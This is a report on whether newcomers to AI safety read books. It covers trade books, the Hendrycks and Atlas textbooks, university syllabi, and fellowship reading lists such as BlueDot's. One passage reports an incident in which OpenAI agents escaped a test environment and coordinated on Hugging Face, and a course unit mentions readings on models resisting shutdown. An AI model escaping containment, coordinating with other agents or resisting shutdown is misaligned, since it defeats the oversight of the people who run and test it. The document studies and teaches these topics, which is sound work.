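# Do newcomers to AI safety read books about it?

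## The books, the alternatives, and what counts as reading

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence, including harm from faults in present systems and from future systems that people could no longer control. A newcomer, meaning someone in roughly their first year of learning about the subject, can start with a book or with shorter material on the web. The books are either trade books, which publishers sell to the general public, or textbooks, which teachers can build a course on. The shorter material is mostly free, and course organisers arrange it into reading lists. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses in the field, also keeps a public page of such lists.

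Several of these works are on websites, so this report uses "book" loosely to mean a single continuous work of about 200 pages or more, in print or online, that covers AI safety as a whole or argues one case about it.

### The trade books

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the oldest of the four main trade books. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a journal review, divides it into three parts that follow its subtitle: the paths by which machines might exceed human intelligence in nearly every area, the dangers if they did, and strategies for avoiding those dangers. Much of the argument rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones,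 such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. If both are right, a very capable system with a carelessly chosen goal is dangerous by default. According to Brundage, earlier writing on the topic consisted mostly of conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books, so a newcomer in 2015 who wanted one rigorous treatment had few alternatives. The book's age now makes it less suitable as an introduction. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* cautions that it has little on modern deep learning, the method behind current AI systems.

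Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. Russell objects that AI researchers build machines to pursue fixed objectives, which may leave out things that people care about. His remedy, summarised in *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019) by his research centre, CHAI, is to design machines that are uncertain about the human preferences they have to satisfy. Such a machine has a reason to ask people what they want and to defer to them. An updated UK edition with a new afterword followed in September 2023, according to CHAI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023).

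*The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020), the longest of the four at nearly 500 pages, is a work of history and reporting. It begins with systems already in use, such as résumé filters with a gender bias and algorithms that appear to assess Black and white defendants differently, then turns to the researchers trying to make machine learning do what people intend. CHAI's *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020) describes the book as a chronicle of technical AI safety and lists more than a dozen CHAI researchers whose work appears in it.

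*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and is the shortest, at about 250 pages. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, wrote it for a wide audience. They argue that an artificial superintelligence would wipe out humanity, describe one way this might happen, and call for an immediate halt to its development. MIRI said in *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) that a main goal was to get everyone talking about the situation, including policymakers and technical people. It also published discussion questions for reading groups alongside the book.

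### The textbooks

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research and advocacy organisation Center for AI Safety, wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) to bring together scattered knowledge about AI risk for readers who have studied neither AI nor philosophy. The book has eight chapters in three parts, the first on the risks and the basics of current AI, the second on safety, and the third on ethics and society. The subjects it introduces include game theory, complex systems and international relations (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, 2024). The publisher recommends the book to upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates, and lists chapters of between 41 and 84 pages. It is free to read online, and is also available in print and as an audiobook.

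The PDF is 603 pages long, but Hendrycks calls it "skimmable and somewhat modular" and invites readers to choose their chapters. A student who reads three of the eight chapters has therefore used the book as its author intended, which makes it harder to count the people who have finished it.

The other textbook, *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), comes from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and has nine chapters. The first four cover AI capabilities, risks, strategies for reducing those risks, and governance. The other five are more technical and include the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should do, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A funding application for the Atlas on Manifund, a site where donors support projects, describes it as a literature review of more than 600 pages. It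 also compares the Atlas with Hendrycks's textbook, which covers evaluations, monitoring and interpretability in a single subsection, while the Atlas gives evaluations and interpretability a chapter each.

Its writers complained in an earlier Manifund application that AI safety courses relied on a patchwork of links to blog posts and papers. They argued that a post written for insiders assumed knowledge of other posts, so students usually had to follow several links to understand a single concept. The terms also varied between readings. A student might meet "specification gaming", "reward hacking" and "proxy gaming" in successive readings and have to work out how far they overlapped (all three concern systems that score well on a stated objective without doing what their designers wanted). The writers had taught from these reading lists, but they were also asking for money to produce the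 alternative, so they had an interest in stressing the lists' faults.

They also planned for partial reading by including a one-page summary of each chapter and a one-paragraph summary of each section, and by putting proofs and code in appendices.

### Reading lists, forums, videos and podcasts

A curated reading list is a course or web page that assigns selected papers, posts and videos by many authors in a set order. Courses usually separate core resources, which participants should read before or during a session, from optional further resources. Either category can include a whole book or a single chapter, but many more people are likely to open a book if it is listed as core.

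Lists also differ in when the reading happens. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week, student-run reading group that assigns no work outside its weekly meetings, so a 400-page book would fit only in extracts. BlueDot Impact lets local groups run its curriculum, and in its sample advertisement for these groups, participants are told to do the readings and exercises beforehand.

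The directory AISafety.com has a *Self-study* page. Its entries include a 75-minute course from the AI company Google DeepMind and a set of "sequences" (ordered series of posts) from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Some sequences are as long as a book, and a sequence by a single author on a single argument is close to being a book.

Individual posts appear mainly on two connected sites, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, an older forum about human reasoning. According to the directory's *Media channels* page, only approved researchers can take part on the Alignment Forum, but its posts also go up on LessWrong, where anyone can comment. The page also lists two YouTube channels: Robert Miles, which has explainer videos and is described there as the most popular AI safety education channel, and Rational Animations, which makes animated films. Podcasts offer long interviews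 with researchers. The directory sorts its recommendations by format because many newcomers ask for a particular one, according to the announcement *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc* (2025). Its eight categories are books, articles, blogs, forums, newsletters, podcasts, YouTube channels and accounts on X.

The formats overlap. According to a library record, every chapter of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares ends with a QR code leading to more material online. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made a video about the same book, and the accompanying page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to the authors' other writing and to critics. When Christian's *The Alignment Problem* appeared, an Alignment Forum post gave an extended summary with the writer's opinion. CeSIA's *AI Safety ATLAS* now offers courses, guides and videos around the textbook. A newcomer can thus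 know a book's argument fairly well without opening it, and may truthfully say in a survey that the book influenced them.

### From assignment to influence

"People read the book" can refer to any of five events, and each leaves a different kind of trace.

| Event | Where the evidence comes from | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher or programme assigns the book | Syllabi and curricula | Whether any student got hold of it |
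| The newcomer obtains a copy | Sales and download counts | Whether the copy was for reading, and by whom |
| The newcomer opens it | Course logs, surveys after book giveaways | How far the reader went |
| The newcomer finishes it, or a stated part of it | Course logs, surveys after book giveaways | Whether it made any difference |
| The newcomer does something differently because of it | Recollections of researchers and programme alumni | What the same person would have done without it |

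The people who run a course decide whether to assign, or adopt, a book, and they may give participants an incentive to read it. CeSIA's Atlas course page lists common requirements for a certificate, including attending at least 80% of the sessions and reading the textbook. An organiser can check attendance from a register. The reading requirement has no similar figure, and to enforce it an organiser would need to use a quiz or a log, or judge from discussion who had done the reading.

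The number of people who obtain a book is the easiest thing to count and perhaps the easiest to misread, because some people buy books as presents or to support a cause. On release day, MIRI asked supporters to consider buying a few copies as Christmas gifts, and explained that pre-orders and first-week sales together help determine whether a book becomes a best seller. This is ordinary practice in publishing, but it means that some sales reflect support for the book's message and are weak evidence that people read it. Free online books can be opened without first obtaining a copy, so a visit to the website may come from someone who reads a chapter or someone who closes the tab after ten seconds.

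A useful measure of finishing is the reading rate, meaning the share of people given or assigned a text who read a stated part of it. For *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that part would naturally be the whole book, because it makes a single case. For the two textbooks, it makes more sense to count the chapters that a course assigned. A course log can show that a participant marked a reading as done, but not that they read it, and a survey depends on what people are willing to admit.

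People don't always go from being assigned a book to finishing it to changing careers. Many read books that nobody assigned to them, and a reader can change careers after reading only two chapters.

A book can have many downloads but few readers who finish it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a free textbook has 10,000 downloads, of which 3,000 are repeat downloads by the same people, so 7,000 people have the file. Of these, 2,800 read beyond the contents page and 420 finish. Suppose also that 1,000 people each buy a copy of a paperback, and 420 of them finish it. The textbook has ten times as many copies, but the same number of people finish each book. Downloading the textbook takes one click, while reading 600 pages at two minutes a page takes twenty hours, so most people who download it don't finish it.

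### Who answers, and who is left to ask

Much of the evidence about whether people open and finish books comes from asking them, since nobody can watch them read at home. The response rate is the share of people sent a survey who answered it. When it is low, the results may mislead even if every answer is truthful, because people who enjoyed a book are more likely to reply than people who never opened it.

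Suppose the seller of the invented paperback writes to all 1,000 buyers, 200 reply, and 150 of those finished the book. The reading rate is 75% among respondents, but the true figure in the example is 42%. The survey alone shows only that the rate lies between 15%, if none of the 800 who did not reply finished, and 95%, if all of them did. In general, with a response rate *r* and a share *f* of respondents who finished, the true share lies between *rf* and *rf* + (1 − *r*). The width of that range is 1 − *r*, the share of people who did not reply, so sending the survey to twice as many people does not narrow it if the same proportion reply. In practice the true share is probably nearer the bottom of the range, because people who finished the book are more likely to reply, but the survey cannot show how much nearer.

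Survivorship bias affects the evidence on influence, because investigators ask only people who stayed in the field what brought them in. Suppose 60 of 100 AI safety researchers said that *Superintelligence* had drawn them to the subject (another invented figure). We would know what share of researchers credit the book, but not what share of its readers became researchers, which somebody deciding whether to give it to newcomers would want to know. The sample leaves out readers who found the book unconvincing, or who agreed with it but stayed in their jobs.

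Someone who entered the field in 2015 had much less to choose from than someone who entered in 2026, so a researcher's fond memory of Bostrom may reflect what was available then more than what works now. A book with a famous title is also easier to recall ten years later than the forum post that led to it. An investigator can partly avoid these problems by following everyone who received a book or joined a course on a given date, including those who lost interest.

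## What university courses assign

What courses assign is easier to document than what students read, because many universities publish their syllabi. Teachers can also require a book and grade students on it, so a course taken for credit is a likely place to find a textbook in use.

The eleven courses below are from five countries and ran, or were due to run, in 2025 or 2026. They came from nine web searches in English. Six searches named Hendrycks's textbook or the *AI Safety Atlas*, so courses that use one of the two were more likely to turn up. The sample is small and can't show what share of all universities set a book, but if its count of textbook courses is wrong, it probably makes the textbooks look more popular than they are.

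A philosophy or law course might assign a trade book such as *Superintelligence*, but these searches would probably miss it if the course title didn't include "AI safety". Open Syllabus, a large database that counts how often teachers assign each title and in which disciplines, would be a better source, but the searches did not cover it, so this section has no such counts.

### Eleven courses from 2025 and 2026

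Only one of the eleven courses works through a safety book. Joschka Boedecker and Shengchao Yan ran a seminar at the University of Freiburg in Germany in the winter of 2025/26, in which students presented and discussed Hendrycks's textbook. The seminar had one session for each of the book's eight chapters, with six weeks between the introductory lecture and the first chapter, partly for reading. Boedecker and Yan also pointed students to the audiobook and to Hendrycks's video lectures, so a student could prepare without reading the chapter.

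Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, lists the same book only as suggested reading in the outline for *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a graduate course at the Fields Institute. The outline also suggests the curriculum of a programme called the Iliad Intensive. Students' grades depend on a final project, so not reading the book doesn't directly affect them.

Scott Niekum tells students in *CS 690S* (2026), a course on AI alignment at UMass Amherst, that "there will be no textbook." The class schedule links to the required readings instead. He usually assigns two for each class, and students submit a written critique of each one the night before. After the introductory class, 23 classes have a topic, so the semester includes about 45 readings.

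Three more courses rely on shorter texts. For Harvard University's *CS 2881R* (2025), Boaz Barak marks certain papers, reports and essays, but no books, as reading to do before class. Some weeks have no readings listed. Peter Henderson gives students in Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025) a list of papers each week and lets them choose from it or propose their own. In RWTH Aachen's *Safety in AI Seminar, Winter Term 2025/2026* (2025), each pair of students starts from recently published research that the organisers assign.

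It is unclear whether the remaining five courses use a book. Saarland University's *LLM safety (UdS, Winter 25-26)* (2025) is a seminar on recent research into large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Students in UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) have weekly readings and keep a log with a one-paragraph summary of them. IIT Kharagpur's *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026) and the University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), a five-day course, give topics and assessment but no reading list. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) gives only a short description and recommended background. Tübingen's separate catalogue entry, also titled *AI Safety*, has a field for literature, but the department used it to list prior coursework.

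| Course | Country and term | Safety book | Other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Freiburg, seminar on Hendrycks | Germany, winter 2025/26 | Hendrycks, all eight chapters | Talks and a podcast, as extra resources |
| Fields Institute | Canada, autumn 2026 | Hendrycks, optional | Another curriculum and lecture notes, also optional |
| UMass Amherst | US, spring 2026 | None | Usually two linked readings per class |
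| Harvard University | US, autumn 2025 | None listed | Papers, reports and essays |
| Princeton University | US, spring 2025 | None listed | Papers that students choose |
| RWTH Aachen | Germany, winter 2025/26 | None mentioned | Recent research, assigned to pairs |
| Saarland University | Germany, winter 2025/26 | Unclear | Recent research |
| UC San Diego | US, autumn 2025 | Unclear | Weekly readings with a log |
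| IIT Kharagpur | India, spring 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| University of Oxford | UK, October 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| University of Tübingen | Germany, summer 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

Of the six courses whose reading is reasonably clear, one works through a book, one suggests a book and four use no book. None of the six lists any of the four main trade books, and none requires selected chapters of a safety book, although Hendrycks invites readers to pick chapters. Book use was this low even though the searches favoured the textbooks.

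The students' backgrounds may explain part of this. Most of the courses are for master's or doctoral students, and several of the teachers expect a technical background. Barak wants students who can handle proofs and know machine learning at undergraduate level, while Niekum recommends graduate-level machine learning. Even students who are new to AI safety would therefore already know much of what is in Hendrycks's chapter on the fundamentals of AI. The sample is weak evidence of what a history undergraduate would be asked to read.

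### A text on the syllabus

Even a required book may play little part in the teaching. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework (2026)* describes a general AI course, not a safety course, with 46 students at the University of Washington Bothell. The instructor compares two versions of the syllabus and warns readers not to assume that a listed text shaped the course. The textbook entry recorded only what was assigned, and the teaching relied on projects, in-class exercises and the instructor's own materials.

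A long reading list can mislead in the same way. At Princeton University, Henderson's list for the week on alignment has 18 items. Over the semester, students must write at least four responses to papers and take part in two debates, each about one or two papers. They also comment on the papers that other groups debate, but they can pass without opening most of the listed readings.

Grading gives a rough idea of how seriously a teacher takes the reading. At UMass Amherst, written critiques count for 20% of the grade, and short in-class quizzes on the readings and homework count for another 20%. At UC San Diego, the reading log counts for 5%. These percentages don't measure how many students do the reading.

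### The 2026 survey of curricula

Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) also used public syllabi and course pages for *Beyond Prompting*, a paper in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. They examined how courses teach students to recognise failures in AI systems, test for them and argue for remedies. They chose courses they considered representative and did not describe a search procedure. They call the result "illustrative rather than exhaustive", so, like the eleven courses above, it is not a census.

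The survey's table has nine entries, six under the heading "Global" and three from Japan. One entry is BlueDot Impact, which is not a university, and another covers Japanese workshops and seminars that carry no credit. The survey found that the university courses outside Japan follow a common pattern: students learn how current models work, then study safety concepts such as robustness and interpretability, and then design tests or analyse failures. The Japanese courses put more weight on ethics and general knowledge about AI, with less technical practice.

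The table lists each course's level, orientation, teaching methods and amount of technical practice, but has no column for set texts. "Readings" appears among the teaching methods for three of the nine entries, without titles, so the table doesn't show whether a course assigns a textbook or papers. The ratings for technical practice are also a little inconsistent with the text. Tan and colleagues say in the text that all the global courses have at least some technical practice, but their table marks the courses at Princeton and MIT as "Limited", which its key defines as little or none.

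Stanford's CS120, one of the surveyed courses, was based mainly on technical research papers, according to its autumn 2024 syllabus, which also referred students to guides for reading such papers (Stanford University, 2024). The course had weekly quizzes on the lectures and required readings. That run of the course was slightly too early for the sample above, but it fits the same pattern.

Tan and colleagues also taught their own seven-week course at a Japanese science and engineering university, with 35 students in 2024. The work outside class included reading notes and group discussion, and for one week they mention "suggested articles, blogs, etc". Attendance, a midterm presentation and a final project made up the whole grade. Nineteen students answered the university's questionnaire at the end, which covered what they had learned, their engagement and their satisfaction, but not what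 they had read.

### Instructors' reasons

Few syllabi explain why they assign no book. Barak is an exception because he planned his Harvard course in public, asking LessWrong readers what he should cover in *Call for suggestions* (2025). He intended about 80% of the course to be technical and to cover research papers and results. He also wanted to learn something himself, so he hoped to include recent findings that take some work to understand. He added that he had never been able to teach from someone else's material and had often ended up writing a textbook for a course.

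This is a preference about teaching more than a judgement of the available books. Barak did not assign the textbook by Hendrycks, but in an endorsement at the front of it he calls it "very much worth reading" even for people who disagree with some of its arguments. People who replied to his post named papers, forum posts and other people's courses, but none of the four trade books or the two textbooks.

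A more general problem for books is how recent the assigned material is. A 2025 Harvard University course assigned four items to read in advance for the week on whether AI could speed up its own development, and at least three were from that year. An earlier week included the 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. A textbook published in 2024 could not have discussed any of the 2025 items.

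Other parts of the subject change more slowly. Henderson's lists at Princeton include papers from 2016 to 2018 on how an AI system can learn what people want. Niekum spends several classes on inverse reinforcement learning, a method older than today's chatbots for working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. A teacher could set a book for this material and use papers for the rest. Liokumovich comes closest to doing so. He suggests Hendrycks's book but warns that the course contents may change because the field is developing so quickly.

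Grey and colleagues, who write the Atlas, said in a funding application that keeping up with the literature had become increasingly difficult and that they had started using AI tools to go through new sources. They estimated that upgrading a section would take at least 20 hours. With three to five sections in a chapter, that is at least 60 to 100 hours per chapter, or 540 to 900 hours for all nine. By contrast, a teacher who has found a better paper can add it to a reading list in place of an old one in a few minutes.

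Ryan Kidd, who helped fund the Atlas, suggested in a comment on Manifund, however, that a university course on current topics might be slower to update than an online textbook and might stay tied to one institution. This is plausible for a course that a teacher repeats every two years from old slides, but less plausible for Barak's.

Papers also suit courses that train researchers. In Henderson's debates, which imitate peer review, some students argue for accepting a paper, others criticise it, and the class scores it before and after. Niekum's students must identify a strength, a weakness and a possible follow-up study in their critiques. Either exercise would be hard to do with a 600-page survey of the field.

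A reading list can also include writers who disagree. *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, a write-up of Barak's first class, describes two contrasting readings about the future of AI. One is by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through society, as electricity did, and reject the idea of AI as a potentially superintelligent species. A good textbook can summarise their view, but students would then be reading an account by someone who may not share it.

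Courses assign books mainly because the alternatives are hard to learn from. *About This Course (2024)*, written for a Toronto course on alignment in winter 2024, says that many of the field's basic ideas are scattered across the internet in forms that newcomers struggle to absorb or evaluate. The Atlas makes the same complaint. The Toronto instructor lectured on the poorly organised topics and had students present papers on the well-covered ones, such as robustness. Lectures can therefore replace part of a textbook, and when teachers publish them, other courses can use them too. Liokumovich links to notes from courses at Toronto, Cornell and Harvard.

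Teachers may also choose books for their breadth. The Freiburg organisers say that safe and ethical AI goes beyond technical problems and has to be examined from many viewpoints, and Hendrycks takes the same approach. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes a 2023 course that combined philosophy, AI safety and the study of science and technology in society. Its designer wanted an alternative to BlueDot's curriculum, and the required reading for its students, who came from many majors, included extracts from books. Two courses are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that teachers use books when their students don't share a technical background.

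### The Turing Seminar

One substantial university course, the Turing Seminar, uses the *AI Safety Atlas*. It is an accredited course at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Paris and ENS Paris-Saclay, and is part of the MVA, a master's programme in machine learning. The Atlas's writers say about 100 students take the seminar each year.

Segerie, who teaches the seminar, also co-wrote the Atlas. The seminar came first, with an original syllabus loosely based on BlueDot's curriculum, and the plan on Manifund was to adapt it into a textbook. Students read early versions of the textbook, and the writers revised them in response. Jeanne Salle, a contributing author, has also taught the seminar at ENS Ulm.

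CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists the seminar as seven two-hour sessions and a project. The Atlas has nine chapters, so if the seminar covered them all, some would have to share a session. Reading all of its 600 or more pages would mean at least 85 pages per session, a heavy load for one master's course. Although the course is built around the Atlas, students may not have to read all of it.

When an author assigns their own book, that is weak evidence that other teachers would choose it. The author knows the text, agrees with its emphasis and can explain the unclear parts in class. An independent instructor has to decide that the book is better than the alternatives, including their own notes. The author's course does show that the text can support a real course, and in this case it gave the writers students to test drafts on.

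CeSIA's *Impact* counts about 150 university students a year using the Atlas and attributes this adoption to course organisers who choose the material on merit and return to it every semester. But about 100 of the 150 are in the Turing Seminar, whose organiser helped write the material. The others are at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, where a local AI safety group runs a reading group. Only two of the 33 entries in CeSIA's list of courses are described as a "university course", and both are for the ENS seminar.

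I found no independent instructor who assigned the Atlas in a course for credit. I found two independent courses that use Hendrycks's textbook, a seminar at Freiburg, where it is the core text, and a course at Toronto, where it is optional. The Freiburg seminar has far fewer students than the figure of 100 a year, but it is better evidence that the book appeals to teachers. It also had more interested students than places, although the subject may have attracted them more than the book did.

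## What fellowships and training programmes assign

Many newcomers learn about AI safety on short, non-credit courses run by student groups and non-profit organisations, which often call them fellowships. Participants usually read alone and then meet in small groups. BlueDot Impact describes its courses as the main entry point into the field. Its reading lists contain almost no books, and many student groups use similar lists. Fewer programmes teach from a textbook, usually the Atlas.

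### From a Cambridge reading group to BlueDot Impact

BlueDot's curriculum began with a reading group in Cambridge, England, that discussed technical papers on AI safety. Newcomers couldn't follow the conversation and didn't come back, while the regulars kept having to explain the same basic ideas. One of the people involved, who later co-founded BlueDot, started work with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, on an introductory curriculum that became the AI Safety Fundamentals course. The organisers tried it with a couple of groups in Cambridge, took it online when the pandemic began, and received 230 applications for the second run. Reynolds (2023), in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, describes BlueDot as a spin-off from Effective Altruism Cambridge, the local group of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

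The organisers built the course from links because most of the material already existed but nobody had put it in order. In 2020, beginners were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum or to talk to researchers. Beginners had trouble telling an important post from a half-finished idea, and researchers didn't have time to explain the basics to everyone who asked. The organisers concluded that much of a course's value came from choosing the best existing texts.

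They also had no textbook to adopt, because Hendrycks's book and the Atlas did not appear until 2024. *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* were available, but neither would have prepared people to discuss recent technical papers, as the course was originally meant to do.

Some people already in the field thought the course was unnecessary because serious students could find the sources themselves. The organisers replied that this took even very able people a lot of time, and that someone searching alone might miss the most important ideas. They disagreed about whether to organise the links, and replacing them with a book was not part of the disagreement.

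In the organisers' experience, most participants had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before they applied. Participants who are assigned only links may therefore already have read a book on the subject.

By 2023 the course took about 30 hours over eight weeks, including a project, according to Reynolds. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* from that period, on using AI systems to find faults in other AI systems, has ten optional readings and four core ones that should take 90 minutes. In notes beside the links, BlueDot tells participants who don't know complexity theory which section of a paper to skip, and elsewhere recommends a blog post over the full paper.

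### A 2026 syllabus, unit by unit

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour course in six units, which participants complete in six days or six weeks. The count below covers twelve sections. In Unit 3, participants can choose one of four AI companies to study, and the count includes only the Anthropic option. The reading lists date from different months of 2026, so the totals are approximate and may not match what any one group received.

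BlueDot Impact's Unit 1 introduces the difficulty of building AI safely. Its six core items include BlueDot's article "What is AI alignment?", a video about specification gaming, and a report on the risks of many AI systems interacting.

*Unit 2*, on training, starts with four core items about keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data, including the paper *Deep Ignorance*. BlueDot Impact then assigns a video and two explanatory articles on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. A section on further safety techniques has three core items and eight optional ones. Four of the optional items are about debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. The original paper on debate was core reading in the 2023 course.

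*Unit 3* covers evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Its four core items include two readings on whether models resist shutdown or choose harm over failure. Two more cover testing at AI companies. Participants who choose the Anthropic option also get the company's safety policy and two system cards, the long documents that AI companies publish about new models.

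Unit 4, on interpretability, includes an interview with a leading researcher and an article that calls the main approach misguided. Its practical section is closer to current research, with papers on subjects such as hidden objectives in language models.

Unit 5 covers how people could use an AI system safely even if it were dangerous, and then threats to society, such as pandemics and coups. In Unit 6, participants read about careers and choose what to work on.

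| Unit | Core items | Optional items | BlueDot's time for the core items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The technical challenge | 6 | 4 | 1 h 50 min |
| 2. Training safer models | 10 | 10 | 1 h 35 min |
| 3. Detecting danger | 9 | 11 | 40 min for four items; no time given for the others |
| 4. Understanding AI | 9 | 9 | 1 h 35 min |
| 5. Minimising harm | 8 | 1 | 1 h 40 min |
| 6. Start contributing | 4 | 5 | 35 min |
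| Total | 46 | 40 | 7 h 55 min for 41 items |

None of the 86 items is a book or a book chapter. The lists give titles without authors or formats, so any further breakdown is approximate. Of the 46 core items, 11 are probably BlueDot's own articles, about 18 seem to be posts or web pages by other people and organisations, and 8 are research papers or reports. The remaining nine are five videos, a podcast and three company documents.

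BlueDot started writing its own articles partly because its course designers often found no existing text that explained the idea they wanted to teach. If the estimate of 11 articles is right, they make up about a quarter of the core items. They cover subjects including alignment, human feedback, interpretability and AI control, several of which have sections or chapters in the Atlas. BlueDot has written something like parts of a textbook, but it publishes them separately and places them among other people's work.

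### Book extracts and updates

BlueDot Impact has used extracts from longer works in other courses. In 2024 it made a podcast of the readings for its governance course, and one episode is the section on rogue AIs from Hendrycks's textbook. That section takes up about 25 minutes of the textbook's 17-hour audiobook. An early 2026 version of BlueDot's general introductory course included one chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a long online essay about the race to build advanced AI (BlueDot Impact, *Unit 4*).

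In both cases, participants read a small part of a longer work alongside unrelated readings. Someone who read the Hendrycks extract could truthfully say they had used the textbook on a course, but would have read about 11 pages of it.

BlueDot Impact treats long company documents the same way. In *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card*, a unit for its governance course, participants read four named parts of the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They also read the main findings and limitations of an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. The investigation covered an incident in June and July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and coordinated on the website Hugging Face. The two readings should take 50 minutes in total.

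This unit also shows how quickly a course made of links can change. The system card came out two months after the incident, and BlueDot had a lesson on both by early December. Its introductory course, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, now has a section on responding to the incident as well. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

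Frequent revision is a drawback for people who want a settled account of the subject. Another 2026 outline of the technical course teaches interpretability before evaluations and has three company options instead of four, so two people who took "the BlueDot course" in the same year may have read quite different things.

BlueDot recommends that people take the introductory course first. The course page addresses someone who has "read some essays, watched the talks" and now wants to act. This suggests that BlueDot doesn't expect applicants to have read a book, though the page is advertising copy rather than a survey.

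### Why student groups copied the list

A student group can save a lot of work by using BlueDot's curriculum for its course. TAISI, a group in Toronto, says its autumn 2025 alignment fellowship is almost a copy of it. The eight weeks start with an introduction to language models, go on to human feedback and interpretability, and end with ways to contribute to the field. MIT AI Alignment's student-run reading group still uses the name "AI Safety Fundamentals" and covers similar topics, but it changes its own curriculum between terms. Its second week was called "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory" in spring 2026 and "Trends & Timelines" by summer.

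Lucy and Josh founded UBC AI Safety, a student group at the University of British Columbia. Their weekly policy reading group had no set curriculum, and choosing the readings and planning each session took two to four hours. At that rate, an eight-week course would take 16 to 32 hours to prepare, so students who run a group in their spare time have good reason to copy an existing reading list.

A textbook also saves organisers this work, though. Lucy and Josh used the Atlas for their introductory technical programme, and they note that many other university groups use a combination of sources such as BlueDot's courses. Copying is weak evidence that organisers prefer links over books, because BlueDot's course was available several years before the textbooks and many groups may have kept using what their predecessors used.

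### Programmes built on a book

The Center for AI Safety's textbook and online course are both called *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The Center describes both as non-technical, so they suit a wider audience than BlueDot's technical course, whose participants should know roughly how language models are trained.

The directory page *Self-study* lists another book-based course, an introduction to existential risks (risks of human extinction or permanent collapse) from the Cambridge Long View Initiative. Most of its core reading is from *The Precipice* (2020), a trade book by the philosopher Toby Ord. AI is only one of the risks Ord discusses, so the course is not mainly about AI safety. The directory also lists a 20-day reading challenge that mixes books with articles and includes science fiction.

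More of these programmes use the Atlas than any other book. Of the 33 entries in CeSIA's list of courses, 15 are ML4Good bootcamps, which teach AI safety over about ten days. Another ten belong to AI Safety Collab, an eight-week international programme with an optional four-week project, organised by the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS).

These 25 entries reflect fewer than 25 independent decisions to adopt the book. Six of the ten entries for AI Safety Collab are for local groups that took part in it, such as those in London and Hungary, and in the other four CeSIA lists the Collab itself. ML4Good has a separate entry for each place where it runs a camp. Once its organisers had chosen the Atlas, they could keep using it without reconsidering the alternatives.

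Some programmes also helped develop the text. CeSIA says a group in Gothenburg tried out the material before it was called Atlas, and that the first ML4Good bootcamp "started it all". The bootcamps and the book seem to have developed together, so ML4Good, like the Turing Seminar, did not adopt the book independently.

A bootcamp "using Atlas materials", CeSIA's usual phrase, could be using CeSIA's facilitator guides and other teaching resources and assigning only a few chapters. The list comes from the book's publisher, which has a reason to count generously.

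### The programme at UBC

The UBC group is a more useful case because its founders, Lucy and Josh, have written about the choice. They say the Atlas's chapters are fairly consistent in difficulty, whereas BlueDot might assign a simple post followed by a technical paper, which could leave the same student bored by one and lost in the other. But a couple of their students wanted a variety of readings so they could hear different views of AI safety. Lucy and Josh are not sure which approach is better.

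CeSIA's own page has a more enthusiastic assessment from Josh Thorsteinson, whom it calls the UBC course organiser. He says that for a systematic and concise introduction, the Atlas is "the best and most up-to-date resource I know". His praise may be sincere, but he is not an outsider, since Grey and colleagues thank him in the book's acknowledgements, without saying what for. The doubts in the founders' longer account are probably a better guide to how close the choice was.

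CeSIA's impact page also lists UBC under "Universities", next to the accredited seminar in Paris, but the Vancouver programme has no connection with a degree and belongs with the other student groups. Two undergraduates started the group in their final year and decided against making it an official university club because of the paperwork. Students joined voluntarily and got a free dinner at the meetings.

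### Fitting a book into the time available

A programme can assign only as much of a book as participants have time for outside meetings. Hendrycks's audiobook lasts 16 hours and 53 minutes. A nine-week course at two to three hours a week would provide 18 to 27 hours, enough to hear the whole book if nothing else used that time. If a one-hour weekly discussion came out of that time, 9 to 18 hours would remain, and participants with 9 hours could hear only about half the book.

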